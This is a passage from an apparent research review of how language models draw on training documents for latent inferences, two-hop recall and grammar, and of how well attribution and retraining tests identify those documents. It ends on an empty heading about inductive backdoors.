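The nuclear norm is smallest when x = 1, where it equals 2. At x = 0 it is about 2.24. A preference for a small nuclear norm therefore fills the empty cell with 1, and the model infers that Raul speaks French. A preference for a small sum of squares, 3 + x², would leave the cell at 0. The calculation doesn't depend on what the columns mean, so if the second one were "codes in Java", the model would infer that Raul codes in Java.

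On this theory, the documents behind "Raul speaks French" include the one that gives Raul's city and those that describe other people in Paris. The question doesn't name these other people, and each of their documents is largely redundant, so probably only Raul's document would score highly. The single B document outranked the three A documents in the earlier example in much the same way. The theory also predicts that attribution scores cannot distinguish a valid inference from a false one, because the same process produces both. An auditor who found the right documents would still have to judge whether the link between them was real.

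The theory covers a much simpler network than a language model and a simpler inference than locating a city from distances. It shows that ordinary training can favour shared structure, but it doesn't show that GPT-3.5 identified Paris this way.

### The part that pretraining plays

Wang and colleagues' hypothesis requires the model to have a usable representation of the concept before fine-tuning. In *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, Mehri and Schütze (2026) tested whether the form of that earlier knowledge matters. They took relations that models had already learned, such as which continent a place is in, and replaced each answer with an arbitrary word, so Europe might become "crab" and Asia "zebra". They fine-tuned the models on some of the places, without explaining the rule, and tested them on the others. A model that had learned "crab" for Paris should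 also give "crab" for Munich.

Before fine-tuning, they measured how well a linear probe could read the original answer from the model's activations. A linear probe is a simple classifier that can only take weighted sums of those activations. They tested 70 relations in 11 open models with 2 billion to 27 billion parameters. The relations included bands of latitude and longitude for 300 towns, which resemble what a model would need for Locations.

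The new relation generalised better when the probe performed better, with a correlation of 0.87 to 0.92 in every model. The correlation was still 0.70 to 0.82 after the researchers controlled for how well the model recalled the facts, how often the facts' subjects appear in pretraining text, and the numbers of subjects and answers. Recall predicted generalisation less well, with a correlation of 0.63 to 0.74. A model can therefore state a fact reliably and still be unable to generalise from it.

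The errors followed the same pattern. When a fine-tuned model gave the wrong word for a place, the researchers translated the word back into the answer it stood for. That answer was among the probe's top three in 21.5 percent of the errors, compared with 8.8 percent when they shuffled the wrong answers. It was among the original model's top three in 11.5 percent of the errors, compared with 7.3 percent after shuffling.

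These are correlations, but an experiment with a known map suggests that the link is causal. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) added each city's true coordinates to a transformer's activations throughout training. This raised the model's score for generalising after fine-tuning from 0.17 to 0.90, without any change to the fine-tuning documents. Shuffling the coordinates, so that each city had a consistent but wrong position, left the score at 0.17. The model still fitted the fine-tuning examples but could not generalise from them.

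If GPT-3.5 works in a similar way, it inferred "Paris" largely because of the pretraining documents from which it learned geography. Searching the pretraining data might not recover them, because the map could come from millions of passing references, each with a tiny score. The theory suggests that auditors could still use a probe to predict which inferences a fine-tuning set is likely to produce, even if nobody can list the documents that made them possible.

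Small artificial worlds avoid part of this problem. *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026) gives 5,075 real cities random identification numbers, so a model has to build its map entirely from the training data. Researchers could keep all the documents that taught the model geography and check whether an attribution method finds them.

### The missing attribution test

No one appears to have published an attribution study of any of the five tasks, so these predictions remain untested. There is also little evidence from newer models. Wang and colleagues' work on Gemma 3 is at best a partial replication, because ordinary LoRA training across all layers failed on both tasks they took from *Connecting the Dots*. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) reports a related ability in GPT-4o. After training on descriptions of fictitious chatbots, it could infer which one later training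 examples came from, but GPT-4o mini could not. The original studies date from 2023 and 2024, and no one seems to have fully replicated them on the leading models of 2026.

Steering vectors could make such a study practical. If training changes only a few thousand numbers, the curvature matrix is small enough to compute and invert directly, without approximations such as EK-FAC. Retraining also takes far less computation than retraining a whole model. Researchers could remove all the distances, all the directions or a random half of both, train a new vector each time, and compare the results with the predictions. They would need to repeat each run with many random seeds and choose a place for which the vector works well.

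The same setup could help show whether a model makes the inference during training or only when asked, if researchers also trained larger parts of the model. They could compare influence scores for different questions about one hidden place, such as its name, country and food. If the model has stored a single latent value, all the questions should produce nearly the same ranking of the documents. If it combines remembered observations when asked, the rankings should differ between questions, and removing a few high-ranking documents should change only some of the answers.

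## Two-hop recall

Two-hop recall means answering a question, without writing out any reasoning, by combining two stored facts that share an entity. The question does not name this entity, which researchers call the bridge entity. In the question about where Russ's spouse was born, the bridge entity is Hay, Russ's spouse.

Two-hop questions should be easier to trace than latent facts, because an experimenter can know exactly which documents state each fact. But a correct answer alone isn't enough to tell whether the model combined two sets of documents, one for each fact, or learned the answer from a single document that contained both.

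### Facts learned apart

Balesni and colleagues invented 693 triplets like that of Russ, Hay and the city of Showing. For 450 of them, the training data contained the two single facts and the two-hop question, answered once with the intermediate step and once without it. The two-hop examples were meant to teach the models to combine facts. For the other 243, it contained only the single facts, and the researchers kept the two-hop questions for the test. With 30 phrasings of each fact and two-hop answer, the training data came to 68,580 questions and answers.

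The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o. All four models stayed at chance on the held-out questions when they answered immediately. Accuracy can hide partial learning, so the researchers also measured the loss for the two open models. The loss was about the same for correct answers as for answers shuffled between questions, which suggests that the models had not even begun to combine the facts.

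One possible cause is that the model stores the two facts in the wrong order across its layers. Text passes through the layers once, from first to last, and the model has to look up Hay before it can look up Hay's birthplace. If training stored the marriage in layer 20 and the birthplace in layer 10, the model would identify Hay only after passing the layer that holds the birthplace. But if training assigned facts to layers at random, about half of the pairs would be in the right order, and the models should have answered about half of the questions correctly.

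Balesni and colleagues tested this by making Llama 3 learn the first-hop facts in earlier layers than the second-hop facts. They trained only layers 0 to 12 on the marriages, then only layers 12 to 24 on the birthplaces, then all layers on two-hop questions, and ran this sequence twice. The loss fell slightly but stayed close to chance. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) questions whether models work through the hops in layer order at all.

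The researchers also added a training term that rewarded the model for representing the bridge entity in layer 10, at the end of the phrase that describes it. The model learned to do this for the training questions but not for the held-out ones, and its answers did not improve.

The two facts may need the bridge entity in different forms. Learning that Russ is married to Hay would teach the model to produce the word "Hay", while learning where Hay was born would teach it to respond to "Hay" when the word appears in the text. A model that writes out its reasoning produces the word and then reads it, but one that has to answer immediately would have no way to convert one form into the other.

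These models cannot be used to test attribution on two-hop answers, because they made no inference to trace. A score of zero for the marriage documents would be correct for the answer "Showing".

### Facts learned together

When Balesni and colleagues put each marriage and birthplace in the same training document, always in that order, however, Llama 3 answered some of the held-out questions without writing out intermediate steps. Adding sentences about the couple's heights and climbing trips between the two facts made little difference. Adding facts about three other couples lowered accuracy, and adding facts about ten brought it to chance, although the model still gave the correct answers a higher probability than shuffled ones.

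The researchers suggest that a shared document lets the model learn a direct link from Russ to Showing, because the city follows the name in the same text. If so, the model doesn't need Hay, and answering is closer to recall than to inference.

Attribution is easiest when each document contains both the subject of the question and the answer, in the order the question needs, because the document's gradient should then align well with the query's. Paraphrases would still make one another redundant, but they look alike, so an auditor who finds one near the top of a ranking can easily find the rest.

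If the model had combined facts from separate documents, the ranking could mislead an auditor. The birthplace documents contain the answer, "Showing", and would probably score well. The marriage documents do not contain it and might score poorly, since influence estimates for the invented president of Astrobia fell to nearly zero when the answer was missing from the text. The auditor might then see a page of relevant documents about Hay's birthplace and not realise that the model had also used the marriage documents.

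The experiment with other couples also suggests that a model does not always learn to connect two facts that appear in the same document. If pretraining works the same way, the model may not have learned to connect Russ's marriage with Hay's birthplace from a long web page that mentions the first at the top and the second at the bottom. A search for pages that contain both names would still return that page.

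### Answers that only look like inferences

For questions about the real world, researchers rarely know which facts appeared together in training. Balesni and colleagues also gave 19 models, including versions of Claude, GPT and Llama, real two-hop questions for which each model knew both facts. The models did better when they wrote out their reasoning, though the gap may shrink as models grow. Balesni and colleagues don't treat a correct answer without written reasoning as proof that a model combined the two facts, because it may have memorised the answer in pretraining.

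In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues use the example question "Which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born?" A model might answer "United States" without working out the year, because the actress and the country appeared in the same training text or because the United States is a common answer. They therefore exclude questions whose first entity (here, Johansson) and answer might have appeared together in training.

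If a model takes this shortcut, the documents behind its answer are pages about Johansson that mention the United States, and they need not include her birth year or the location of any Olympics. An attribution method that ranked these pages first would be correct, but a benchmark designed to reward documents about her birth and the 1984 Games would count them as errors. The ranking could help an auditor, because finding both Johansson and the United States in every listed document suggests that the model may not have combined separate facts.

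Another way to detect a shortcut is to look for the bridge entity inside the model. Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, built a dataset called TwoHopFact, with 45,595 two-hop prompts of 52 types, and tested three LLaMA-2 models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters. One prompt asks for the mother of the singer of "Superstition", who is Stevie Wonder. They tested each step separately:

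- For the first hop, they replaced a song by another singer with "Superstition" and checked whether the model's internal state pointed more strongly to Stevie Wonder. Across the dataset, changes of this kind had the expected effect about 70 percent of the time.
- For the second hop, they strengthened that internal signal and checked whether the model's output moved closer to the one it gives when the prompt names Stevie Wonder. This worked about 60 percent of the time.

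By chance, each test would succeed for half of the prompts, and both would succeed for 25 percent. Both succeeded for about 40 percent. The results varied widely by type of question, and for up to 23 percent of the types, both tests succeeded in more than 80 percent of prompts. Larger models did better on the first hop but not on the second.

A model can represent the bridge entity without using it. Finding a representation of Stevie Wonder in the model's internal state suggests that the model learned who sang the song, but doesn't show that the documents about the song contributed to the answer.

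### One new fact and one old fact

Balesni and colleagues found a case that shortcuts cannot explain. They wrote 17 sets of about 20 facts, and each fact linked an invented person to a real thing. For example, one fact was that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on one set at a time, then asked it questions that combined a new fact with one it could have learned earlier, such as who created Hassan-Virtanen's favourite language. No earlier document could have linked her to Scala's creator, Martin Odersky, because the researchers had invented her.

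The models recalled more than 99 percent of the new facts and about 65 percent of the old ones. They answered about 20 percent of the two-hop questions immediately, roughly a third of what they could have answered by combining the facts they recalled.

In this case, the fine-tuning set contains the new fact in a single wording, while the documents that name Odersky as Scala's creator are in the pretraining data. If there are 500 of them, a search of the fine-tuning set would miss 500 of the 501 source documents. It would still return the document about Nadia with a high score, and nothing in the result would show that the others were missing.

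Extending the search to the pretraining data might still miss the pages about Odersky. They are redundant, like the A documents in the three-plus-one example, so each could have a very low score. That would be a problem for an auditor who wants to know what else the model could infer from a new document before training on it. An auditor who only wants to stop the answer can just delete the new fact.

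Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, investigated why models often fail to use new facts. Shi fine-tuned three models on altered facts, such as a new citizenship for a known person, and asked questions that depended on them, such as who leads that person's country. The models could state the new facts but correctly answered only about 30 percent of these questions, compared with 51 to 54 percent of similar questions about facts learned before fine-tuning. In 25 to 56 percent of the errors, the model named the bridge entity instead of the final answer, such as "Japan" when asked for a head of state.

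Shi then examined the models' internal state at the words that described the bridge entity. In Qwen2.5-7B, near the last layer at which the second hop reads the bridge, the state was closer to the new entity than to the old one in only 38 percent of questions after fine-tuning, compared with 23 percent before. When Shi replaced this state with the one the model forms when it reads the new entity's name, accuracy on a fill-in-the-blank version of the questions rose from 21–28 percent to about 55 percent. The model could still use the second fact, but fine-tuning had left the bridge entity in a form the second hop couldn't use. This fits Balesni and colleagues' hypothesis that the two hops need different forms.

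The documents behind a model's error can be in a different dataset from the fact it was taught. For example, a model might be taught that a person has changed citizenship and then be asked who leads that person's country. If it names the leader of the former country, the relevant documents include pretraining text about the old citizenship, even though the model can state the new one.

Shi's remedy is an extra training term that teaches the model to produce the same internal state for a description of the bridge entity as for its name. On the invented people from Balesni and colleagues' benchmark, this raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy from 17 to 49 percent. The model scored 67 percent when the question named the bridge entity, which left little room for improvement. The new facts were the same with and without the extra term, so a document's contribution to an inference can depend on how the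 developer trains on it. But the model had already learned about all the bridge entities in these tests, so the remedy may not work for a bridge like Hay, who first appears in the fine-tuning data.

### Documents that teach a model to combine facts

Experiments on small models trained from scratch suggest that an answer can also depend on a third group of documents, which use the second fact in some other combination. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-layer transformer on facts made of arbitrary symbols, along with two-hop examples for only some of those facts.

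The model learned to combine new pairs of facts if the second fact had already served as a second hop in training, even when the first had never been part of a two-hop example. If the second fact had appeared only on its own, accuracy stayed near chance, however long training lasted. By analogy, if Hay is both Russ's spouse and Ana's best friend, a model might be able to name the birthplace of Russ's spouse only if it had also seen a question like "Where was Ana's best friend born?"

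The researchers trace failures in two-hop recall to the model's upper layers. When the model recalls a single fact, the lower layers find the answer and the upper layers only turn it into a word. In a two-hop question, the lower layers find the bridge entity, and the upper layers have to look up the second fact. The upper layers don't learn to do this for facts that appear only on their own in the training data. Training these layers to answer single-fact questions from internal states instead of words substantially improved the results, without any new two-hop examples.

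This could explain why Balesni and colleagues' models could use an old fact as the second fact but not a new one. Pretraining may well have included texts that combined the identity of Scala's creator with other facts, whereas no training example used a held-out birthplace in a two-hop question. In the experiment with real entities, the new fact always came first. If this explanation is right, the models should fail again when the second fact is new.

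Karmim, Martí and colleagues found a similar limit in English text in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026). They wrote biographies of 100,000 invented people, gave each person a friend and an enemy, and trained small GPT-2 models from scratch. For some people, the training data also included two-hop text, such as a sentence about when someone's friend was born. For the others, it included only plain biographies. They then fine-tuned the models on questions about three-quarters of the first group and tested them on everyone else.

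With the best mix of formats, the smallest model answered 76 percent of the two-hop questions about the remaining people in the first group. For the people with plain biographies, it answered about 1 percent, although it recalled 82 percent of the single facts about them. Accuracy on three-hop questions stayed at about 1 to 2 percent for both groups, whatever the format.

The wording of the two-hop text mattered too. Text that named the friend did not help by itself, while English sentences that left the friend unnamed raised accuracy to 54 percent. Such a sentence already links a person directly to a friend's attribute, so some of this success may be recall. Karmim and colleagues suggest that the models learned associations for particular people rather than a general way of combining facts.

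If larger models work like this, the documents that contribute to an answer about Russ could include some that mention neither Russ nor his marriage, and some that don't look like evidence at all. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) trains models on single facts and on examples that map each bridge entity to itself, so that the first hop produces the entity in the form the second hop needs. A document stating that Hay is Hay would give a reader no information, but it would be one of the answer's sources if the model couldn't combine the facts without it.

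The ability to combine facts can also fade during training. In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) point out that controlled studies usually train a model to predict only the answer, whereas language models learn to predict every token. They wrote 10,000 single facts and 10,000 two-hop sentences in an artificial language, then tested models on questions whose bridge entities had never served as bridges in training. An ordinary transformer and two looped ones, which run the same layers twice, correctly answered at most 1.2 percent of these questions.

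Zhang and Chen then designed a looped model that feeds the bridge entity back into itself as a word. When they trained their most stable version only on answers, its accuracy peaked at an average of 99 percent and stayed high. When they trained it on every token, accuracy peaked at an average of 78 percent and then declined, ending between 14 and 86 percent across runs. During the decline, the model still recalled both facts but no longer performed the second hop reliably.

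A document can therefore stop contributing to an inference while the model can still recall its contents. If an auditor is investigating an answer from an earlier version of a model, influence scores from the final version might point to the wrong sources.

### How often current models combine facts

*ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) tested open models with reasoning switched off. The researchers built questions from facts in Wikidata, a public database, and used a question only if the model could answer each step separately. DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron answered between 37 and 64 percent of two-hop questions from memory, but no more than 12 percent of questions with four or more hops.

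The same models did much better when the prompt contained the facts. They correctly answered every two-hop question and at least 94 percent of three-hop questions, even though all the names were invented and the prompt included 16 irrelevant chains of facts. The models can follow two links, but less reliably when they have to retrieve the facts from their weights.

Some models struggle with two-hop questions even when the facts are in the prompt. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes models with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, that could not reliably beat guessing on a two-hop question about birth years, even though the facts and the question together took up seven short sentences.

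Some of the two-hop answers from memory may also be shortcuts. Detkov and colleagues removed chains in which non-neighbouring entities had a direct link in Wikidata, but two entities can appear on the same web page without such a link. The figures of 37 to 64 percent are therefore best read as an upper estimate of how often the three models combined the facts. Even if the true figures are much lower, a developer cannot assume that a model cannot connect two facts just because they appeared in separate documents.

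### A test with two planted facts

The clearest test of attribution would be to plant the two facts in separate documents and check whether the documents for both facts rank near the top for the two-hop answer. Researchers would first need a model that can combine the facts, which rules out the models Balesni and colleagues trained on facts about Russ and Hay. They could train a small model from scratch, which would let them control every document. They could also fine-tune an OLMo model on new facts about invented people and search its open pretraining data for the facts it had already learned.

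Researchers could confirm that the answer needs both facts by training the small model once on everything, once without the first family and once without the second. If the model still gives the answer without one of the families, it has another way to reach it. They could also remove examples that use the second fact in other combinations, to see whether those examples are also sources of the answer.

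The test should score each family of documents separately and grade a method by the lower score. Suppose each family has 30 documents. One method's top 60 contains all 30 birthplace documents and no marriage documents, while another's contains 15 of each. Both methods find half of the sources, but only the second lets the auditor see that the answer rests on two facts.

Names could also make the test too easy. "Russ" appears in the question and the marriage documents, and "Showing" appears in the answer and the birthplace documents, so BM25 could find both families of documents by matching words. Writing the names differently in the questions and the documents, as Akyürek and colleagues did with Arabic and Roman numerals, would prevent this. Adding documents about Russ's job and about other people born in Showing would show whether a method finds the relevant facts or only matches names.

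If a method failed, two checks would help explain why. The researchers could ask the model about each fact separately to see whether the method can find either family on its own. They could also put both facts in one document and repeat the test to see whether separating the facts caused the failure.

No one seems to have published such a test on training documents. The closest study may be *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (2026), which puts two documents in a model's prompt, one for each hop, and estimates how much each contributes to the answer. For English questions, the first document still contributed to correct answers when the model had failed to identify the bridge entity. This suggests that attribution can detect the first fact even when the intermediate step is not visible. But the method only divided credit between two documents that the researchers had already chosen,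 while an auditor tracing an answer to its training data would have to find both among millions.

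## What retraining shows about indirect evidence

Retraining tests show whether a model needed the documents that an attribution method selects. Several recent studies have run such tests on grammar and on simple facts about the world, but researchers have not yet run them on two-hop answers or latent facts.

An attribution method's precision is the share of the documents it selects that are relevant, and its completeness is the share of all relevant documents that it selects. If a model learned a fact from 1,000 sentences and a method selects ten of them and nothing else, the method's precision is 100 percent and its completeness is 1 percent. Those ten may be enough for a researcher who wants to know how the model learned the fact, but a developer who wants to delete the fact may need all 1,000.

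### How many of the top sentences express the fact

Sindlinger and colleagues measured precision for facts from BEAR, a multiple-choice test, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland. They trained GPT-2 models on two bodies of text: 5.6 billion tokens of Common Corpus, a collection of public-domain and openly licensed documents, and 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia. A model counted as knowing a fact only if it ranked the right answer first for all three wordings of the question. The researchers considered only facts whose two entities appeared together at least ten times in the training text, because the models had little chance of learning the others.

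They then removed the sentences that supported the facts each model had learned, and trained a second model on what was left. The attribution test used only the facts that the first model knew and the second did not, which came to 52 for Common Corpus and 261 for Wikipedia. For each fact, a method had to find the supporting sentences in a pool of about 5 million. The pool included every sentence the researchers had removed for that fact, so sampling could not leave out the right ones.

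To isolate the fact, they subtracted each sentence's influence on a wrong answer from its influence on the right one. A sentence that makes every statement about Paris more likely would score close to zero, while one that favours "Paris is in France" over "Paris is in Germany" would score highly.

Even with this help, at most 35 percent of any method's top ten sentences named both entities for the Common Corpus model, and at most 26 percent did for the Wikipedia model. With K-FAC, 19 percent of the Wikipedia model's top sentences named both entities and 66 percent named only one, such as Paris without France. Some contained the wording of the relation, such as "capital of", with the wrong entity or none.

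The results for grammar were better but uneven. For sentences like "There are few cars", up to 86 percent of the top ten showed the same construction. For reflexives such as "himself", the best figure was 30 percent, while BM25 scored 100 percent, probably because it only had to match the pronoun. The correct sentences were often close to literal matches. For reflexives and for questions such as "Which girls ran?", fewer than 3 percent of these on average used a different word from the query. The highest share, about 30 percent, was for words such as "any" and "ever", which usually need a negation or a question.

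The figures for facts are low partly because the researchers counted a sentence as correct only if it named both entities. They had also removed sentences that mentioned only one of the entities, if that entity appeared fewer than 30,000 times in the corpus. Some of the sentences counted as misses may therefore have been among those whose removal made the model lose the fact. Sentences with one entity are also far more common than sentences with both, and a model could learn from them which answers are likely. The model could have needed well over 26 percent of the top sentences, but the experiment can't show how far over, because the researchers did not remove the single mentions separately.

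### Facts that models learn without the obvious sentences

Removing the supporting sentences had little effect on the models' overall knowledge. Accuracy on the facts with enough support in the corpus fell from 18.8 to 15.1 percent for Common Corpus and from 20.5 to 17.3 percent for Wikipedia. In the same study, though, removing the sentences that showed a grammatical construction usually reduced accuracy to about chance. For "any" and similar words, it fell from 86 to 54 percent, where chance is 50 percent.

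The net drop for facts was small because gains offset part of the losses. The Wikipedia figures imply that the first model knew about 660 facts. The second model missed 261 of them but still knew about 400, although the researchers had removed the supporting sentences for all 660. It also correctly answered about 160 questions that the first model had got wrong. Some of these changes may be due to chance, since the researchers trained each model only once and shuffled the data differently for the two.

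A fact might survive because the filter missed some of the sentences that express it. In *From Data to Knowledge*, Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025) developed the matching method on which Sindlinger and colleagues based their filter. They trained eight language models on Wikipedia and counted, for each BEAR fact, the sentences that named both entities. Accuracy was 79 to 89 percent for facts with at least 1,024 such sentences. But on the curve they fitted to the results, a model still has about a 12 percent chance of answering correctly when there are no such sentences. Blind guessing should do worse, because a question has about 32 possible answers on average. Christoph and colleagues suggest that their simple matching overlooks some sentences, or that other facts let the model make an educated guess.

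Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, tested larger models, the 1-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 2. Starting from early checkpoints, they repeated a short stretch of pretraining with some documents replaced by unrelated ones. They chose facts that the original model first got right at the end of that stretch and continued to get right afterwards. If the model had learned these facts only from documents in that stretch that named both entities, replacing those documents should have left it no more accurate than a baseline that always gives the most common answer to each type of question.

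Accuracy fell but stayed 30.7 to 66.5 percentage points above the baseline, depending on the model and the stretch of training. When the researchers replaced every document that named either entity, the models failed to learn the facts. This affected 17 to 44 percent of the documents, compared with 0.5 to 4.7 percent before. Accuracy on other facts barely changed, so the loss did not come from general damage to the model.

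A limitation of the study is that Nadkarni and colleagues changed only 150 or 500 training steps at a time, so the models could have seen documents with both entities earlier in training. They acknowledge this possibility and add that models might link the two entities through a chain of other documents.

Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, filtered a whole training set instead. They took a model trained on English, enlarged it to 572 million parameters, and continued its training on about 60 billion tokens of Persian text. To measure how many facts the model carried over from English, they first removed those facts from the Persian text. They tested 500 facts, each with five deliberately similar possible answers, so guessing would be right 20 percent of the time.

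| Persian training text | Share of text removed | Accuracy in Persian |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 26.0% |
| Everything | 0% | 46.6% |
| Without sentences that name both the subject and the answer | 0.6% | 40.0% |
| Without any sentence that names the subject | 8.5% | 32.4% |
| Sentences that name the subject replaced with neutral ones | 8.1% | 28.0% |
| Without random sentences that name no subject or answer | 7.8% | 47.2% |

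Removing the sentences with both names lowered accuracy by 6.6 points, less than half of the 14.2 points lost when the researchers removed every sentence about the subject. The random removal shows that the loss did not come from having less text. English knowledge doesn't explain the gap either, because the gap remained on questions that the models got wrong in English. On those questions, accuracy in Persian was 30.1 percent after the narrower removal and 24.4 percent after the wider one.

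Oji and colleagues suspect that the model connected names across sentences. If one sentence names Einstein and the next says only that "he" died in Princeton, their narrower filter would keep both. Nadkarni and colleagues replaced whole documents, so this explanation cannot account for their result, at least within the stretch they changed. The simplest explanation for their result, earlier training on the same kind of text, cannot account for the Persian result, because the filter covered the entire Persian corpus. Each explanation could still be right in its own setting.

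Removing every mention of an entity might lower accuracy simply because the model never becomes familiar with the name. The neutral replacements in the Persian study kept the names in the training data without useful information about them, and accuracy fell further, to 28.0 percent. Unfamiliar names therefore seem unlikely to explain the loss, though Oji and colleagues note that the repetitive replacement sentences may have done some harm themselves.

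Although neither study used attribution to choose what to remove, both found that models learn facts partly from text that mentions only one of the two entities. Most of the sentences that K-FAC ranked highly for the Wikipedia model were of that kind, which makes them look less like errors. An auditor still can't assume that any particular sentence mattered, because the interventions removed such text in bulk.

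### Removing the indirect evidence for grammar

Dai and colleagues did use influence functions to choose what to remove. They studied 15 grammatical phenomena in models with 67 million parameters, trained on 2.4 million sentences from Wikipedia. For each phenomenon, they had pairs of sentences in which only one was grammatical, and a model passed if it gave that one the higher probability. They followed these steps:

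1. Score every training sentence with EK-FAC for how much it supports the model's preference for the grammatical sentences, using only some of the pairs.
2. Use handwritten rules to set aside the direct evidence.
3. Remove the 60,000 most influential sentences that remain, about 2.5 percent of the corpus.
4. Retrain the model and test it on the other pairs.

They repeated this for five models with different starting parameters. Removing the indirect evidence lowered accuracy more than removing matched random sentences for every phenomenon in every model. The average extra drop ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Removing the evidence for one phenomenon lowered accuracy on that phenomenon by a median of 11.4 points, but on the others by only 0.3.

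The researchers compared this with removing 60,000 sentences that they used BM25 to select for sharing words with the test pairs. Five phenomena also had enough direct evidence to remove 60,000 sentences of it. The table shows the average percentage accuracy for those five.

| Phenomenon and example | Full corpus | Random removed | BM25 removed | Direct removed | Indirect removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
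| Verb agreement ("The dress crumples") | 92.6 | 93.1 | 93.0 | 92.3 | 89.9 |
| Agreement across a phrase ("A sketch of lights doesn't appear") | 90.1 | 90.1 | 90.0 | 90.0 | 80.4 |
| Agreement across a relative clause ("Boys that aren't disturbing Natalie suffer") | 73.6 | 76.5 | 78.2 | 69.1 | 64.2 |
| Passive ("Most cashiers are disliked") | 86.9 | 86.6 | 86.5 | 84.0 | 80.8 |
| Quantifiers ("No man has revealed more than 5 forks") | 74.6 | 72.5 | 74.3 | 71.3 | 40.1 |

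Removing the BM25 sentences usually had about the same effect as removing random ones. The clearest exception was questions such as "Should I ever join?", where accuracy was 23 percent without the BM25 sentences and 33 percent without the random ones. Accuracy fell to 4 percent without the indirect evidence. Shared words are therefore a poor guide to which sentences a model needs for grammar, though they work well for finding sentences that state a fact.

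Dai and colleagues removed indirect sentences chosen for their influence but drew the direct ones at random, and their sample left between 13 and 87 percent of the direct evidence in the corpus. The table therefore doesn't show that indirect evidence matters more than direct evidence. A fairer comparison would remove the most influential direct sentences. There is reason to think these matter, because direct evidence was more common among the 60,000 most influential sentences than in the corpus as a whole. For example, sentences like "There aren't many lights darkening" made up 1.2 percent of the corpus and 15 percent of the top 60,000 for that construction.

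Some of the indirect evidence may also be direct evidence that the rules missed. The rule for agreement between "this" or "those" and a noun covered only nouns from the test, so "those products" counted as indirect because "products" was not one of them. Dai and colleagues did not check a sample by hand. Still, much of the evidence does seem meaningfully indirect. One test pair had a reflexive after a subject containing a relative clause, as in "A lot of patients who can sell some couch didn't investigate themselves". One influential sentence for that pair, "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves", has the reflexive but no relative clause. For the 11 phenomena where the comparison was possible, the removed sentences met the structural conditions in the rules 1.3 to 62 times as often as random sentences did, with a median of 4.7.

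The largest drops need a different kind of caution. A model that knew nothing about a construction should choose the grammatical sentence about half the time. On sentences such as "It's herself who Karen criticized", accuracy fell from 55 percent to 6 percent, so the retrained models almost always preferred the ungrammatical version. At 55 percent, the original models had barely learned the construction. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that, for phenomena the models had not learned well, the removal may only have shifted their preferences about the sentence patterns in the test. The smaller drops on well-learned phenomena, such as the fall from 90 to 80 percent for agreement across a phrase, are easier to interpret as lost knowledge.

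### Why beating random removal does not show that a list is complete

Dai and colleagues' experiment is good evidence that influence functions can find indirect evidence a model used. But comparing the removal of listed sentences with random removal tests only whether the list contains sentences that matter more than arbitrary ones. Most sentences in a corpus of millions have little to do with any one construction, so a list could easily pass this test while missing most of the evidence.

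The same study suggests that shorter lists would have been incomplete. For two phenomena, the researchers also removed only the 20,000 most influential indirect sentences. For agreement between "this" or "those" and a noun, the extra drop was 5.4 points with 20,000 sentences removed and 8.6 with 60,000. For verb agreement, it was 1.9 and 3.2 points. Removing either shorter list did more damage than random removal, but removing the next 40,000 sentences as well increased the damage by more than half. The researchers did not try lists longer than 60,000, so it is unclear where the effect would stop growing.

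Even if the effect stops growing, the list may be incomplete, because the method may be unable to recognise the remaining documents. Nadkarni and colleagues also tested exam questions, replacing the 1,000 documents that BM25 ranked highest for each question. On SciQ, a set of science questions, the accuracy of the 1-billion-parameter model fell from 90 to 48 percent, still well above the simple baseline of 25 percent. Preliminary experiments suggested that replacing 2,000 documents per question would change the results very little. The model must have been relying on something else, such as earlier training or documents that the search ranked too low.

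Because of redundancy, influence functions may also miss a group of sentences that has an effect only when the whole group is removed, a limitation that Dai and colleagues acknowledge. In the simplified Russ example, a method that finds 29 of the 30 marriage documents and nothing else has found almost half of the sources, but removing those 29 works no better than removing documents at random, because the remaining document still supplies the fact.

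Conversely, a method that finds all 30 birthplace documents but none of the marriage documents gets a perfect result on the removal test, even though it misses half of the sources. This can happen whenever an inference depends on several facts, because removing any one of them is enough to prevent it.

The grammar and fact experiments give little indication of how often this happens, because Sindlinger and colleagues deliberately excluded properties that emerge from combinations of examples. They still found that interactions between examples played a considerable role, and that facts in particular were hard to isolate.

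The models were also small or barely trained. The largest were the OLMo models, which Nadkarni and colleagues studied only during the first few thousand steps of pretraining. Khaddaj and colleagues' experiments give some reason to expect the results to carry over to larger models, though the sources may be harder to recognise if those models draw on more abstract evidence.

A test that adds documents can catch some of what removal misses. Researchers would train a model without any of the known sources, add back only the documents a method selected, and check whether the inference returns. In the Russ example, adding the 30 birthplace documents would not restore the answer, which would show that the selection was incomplete.

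In a related experiment, Nadkarni and colleagues took facts that the original model learned during one stretch of training and moved the documents naming both entities into the previous stretch. The models learned more of the facts early, but not all of them. Documents that name both entities therefore help, but they aren't always enough, at least with the amount of training the models had received by then.

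But adding documents can also leave sources undetected, since one marriage document and one birthplace document would restore the answer with 58 sources still missing. Even a selection that passes both tests may be incomplete. Suppose a method selects all 30 birthplace documents and only one marriage document. Removing the selection destroys the answer and adding it back restores it, but 29 marriage documents are missing. To discover this, researchers would have to remove the selected marriage document by itself. If the answer survived, they would know to look for other documents that state the same fact.

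## Inductive backdoors and emergent misalignment

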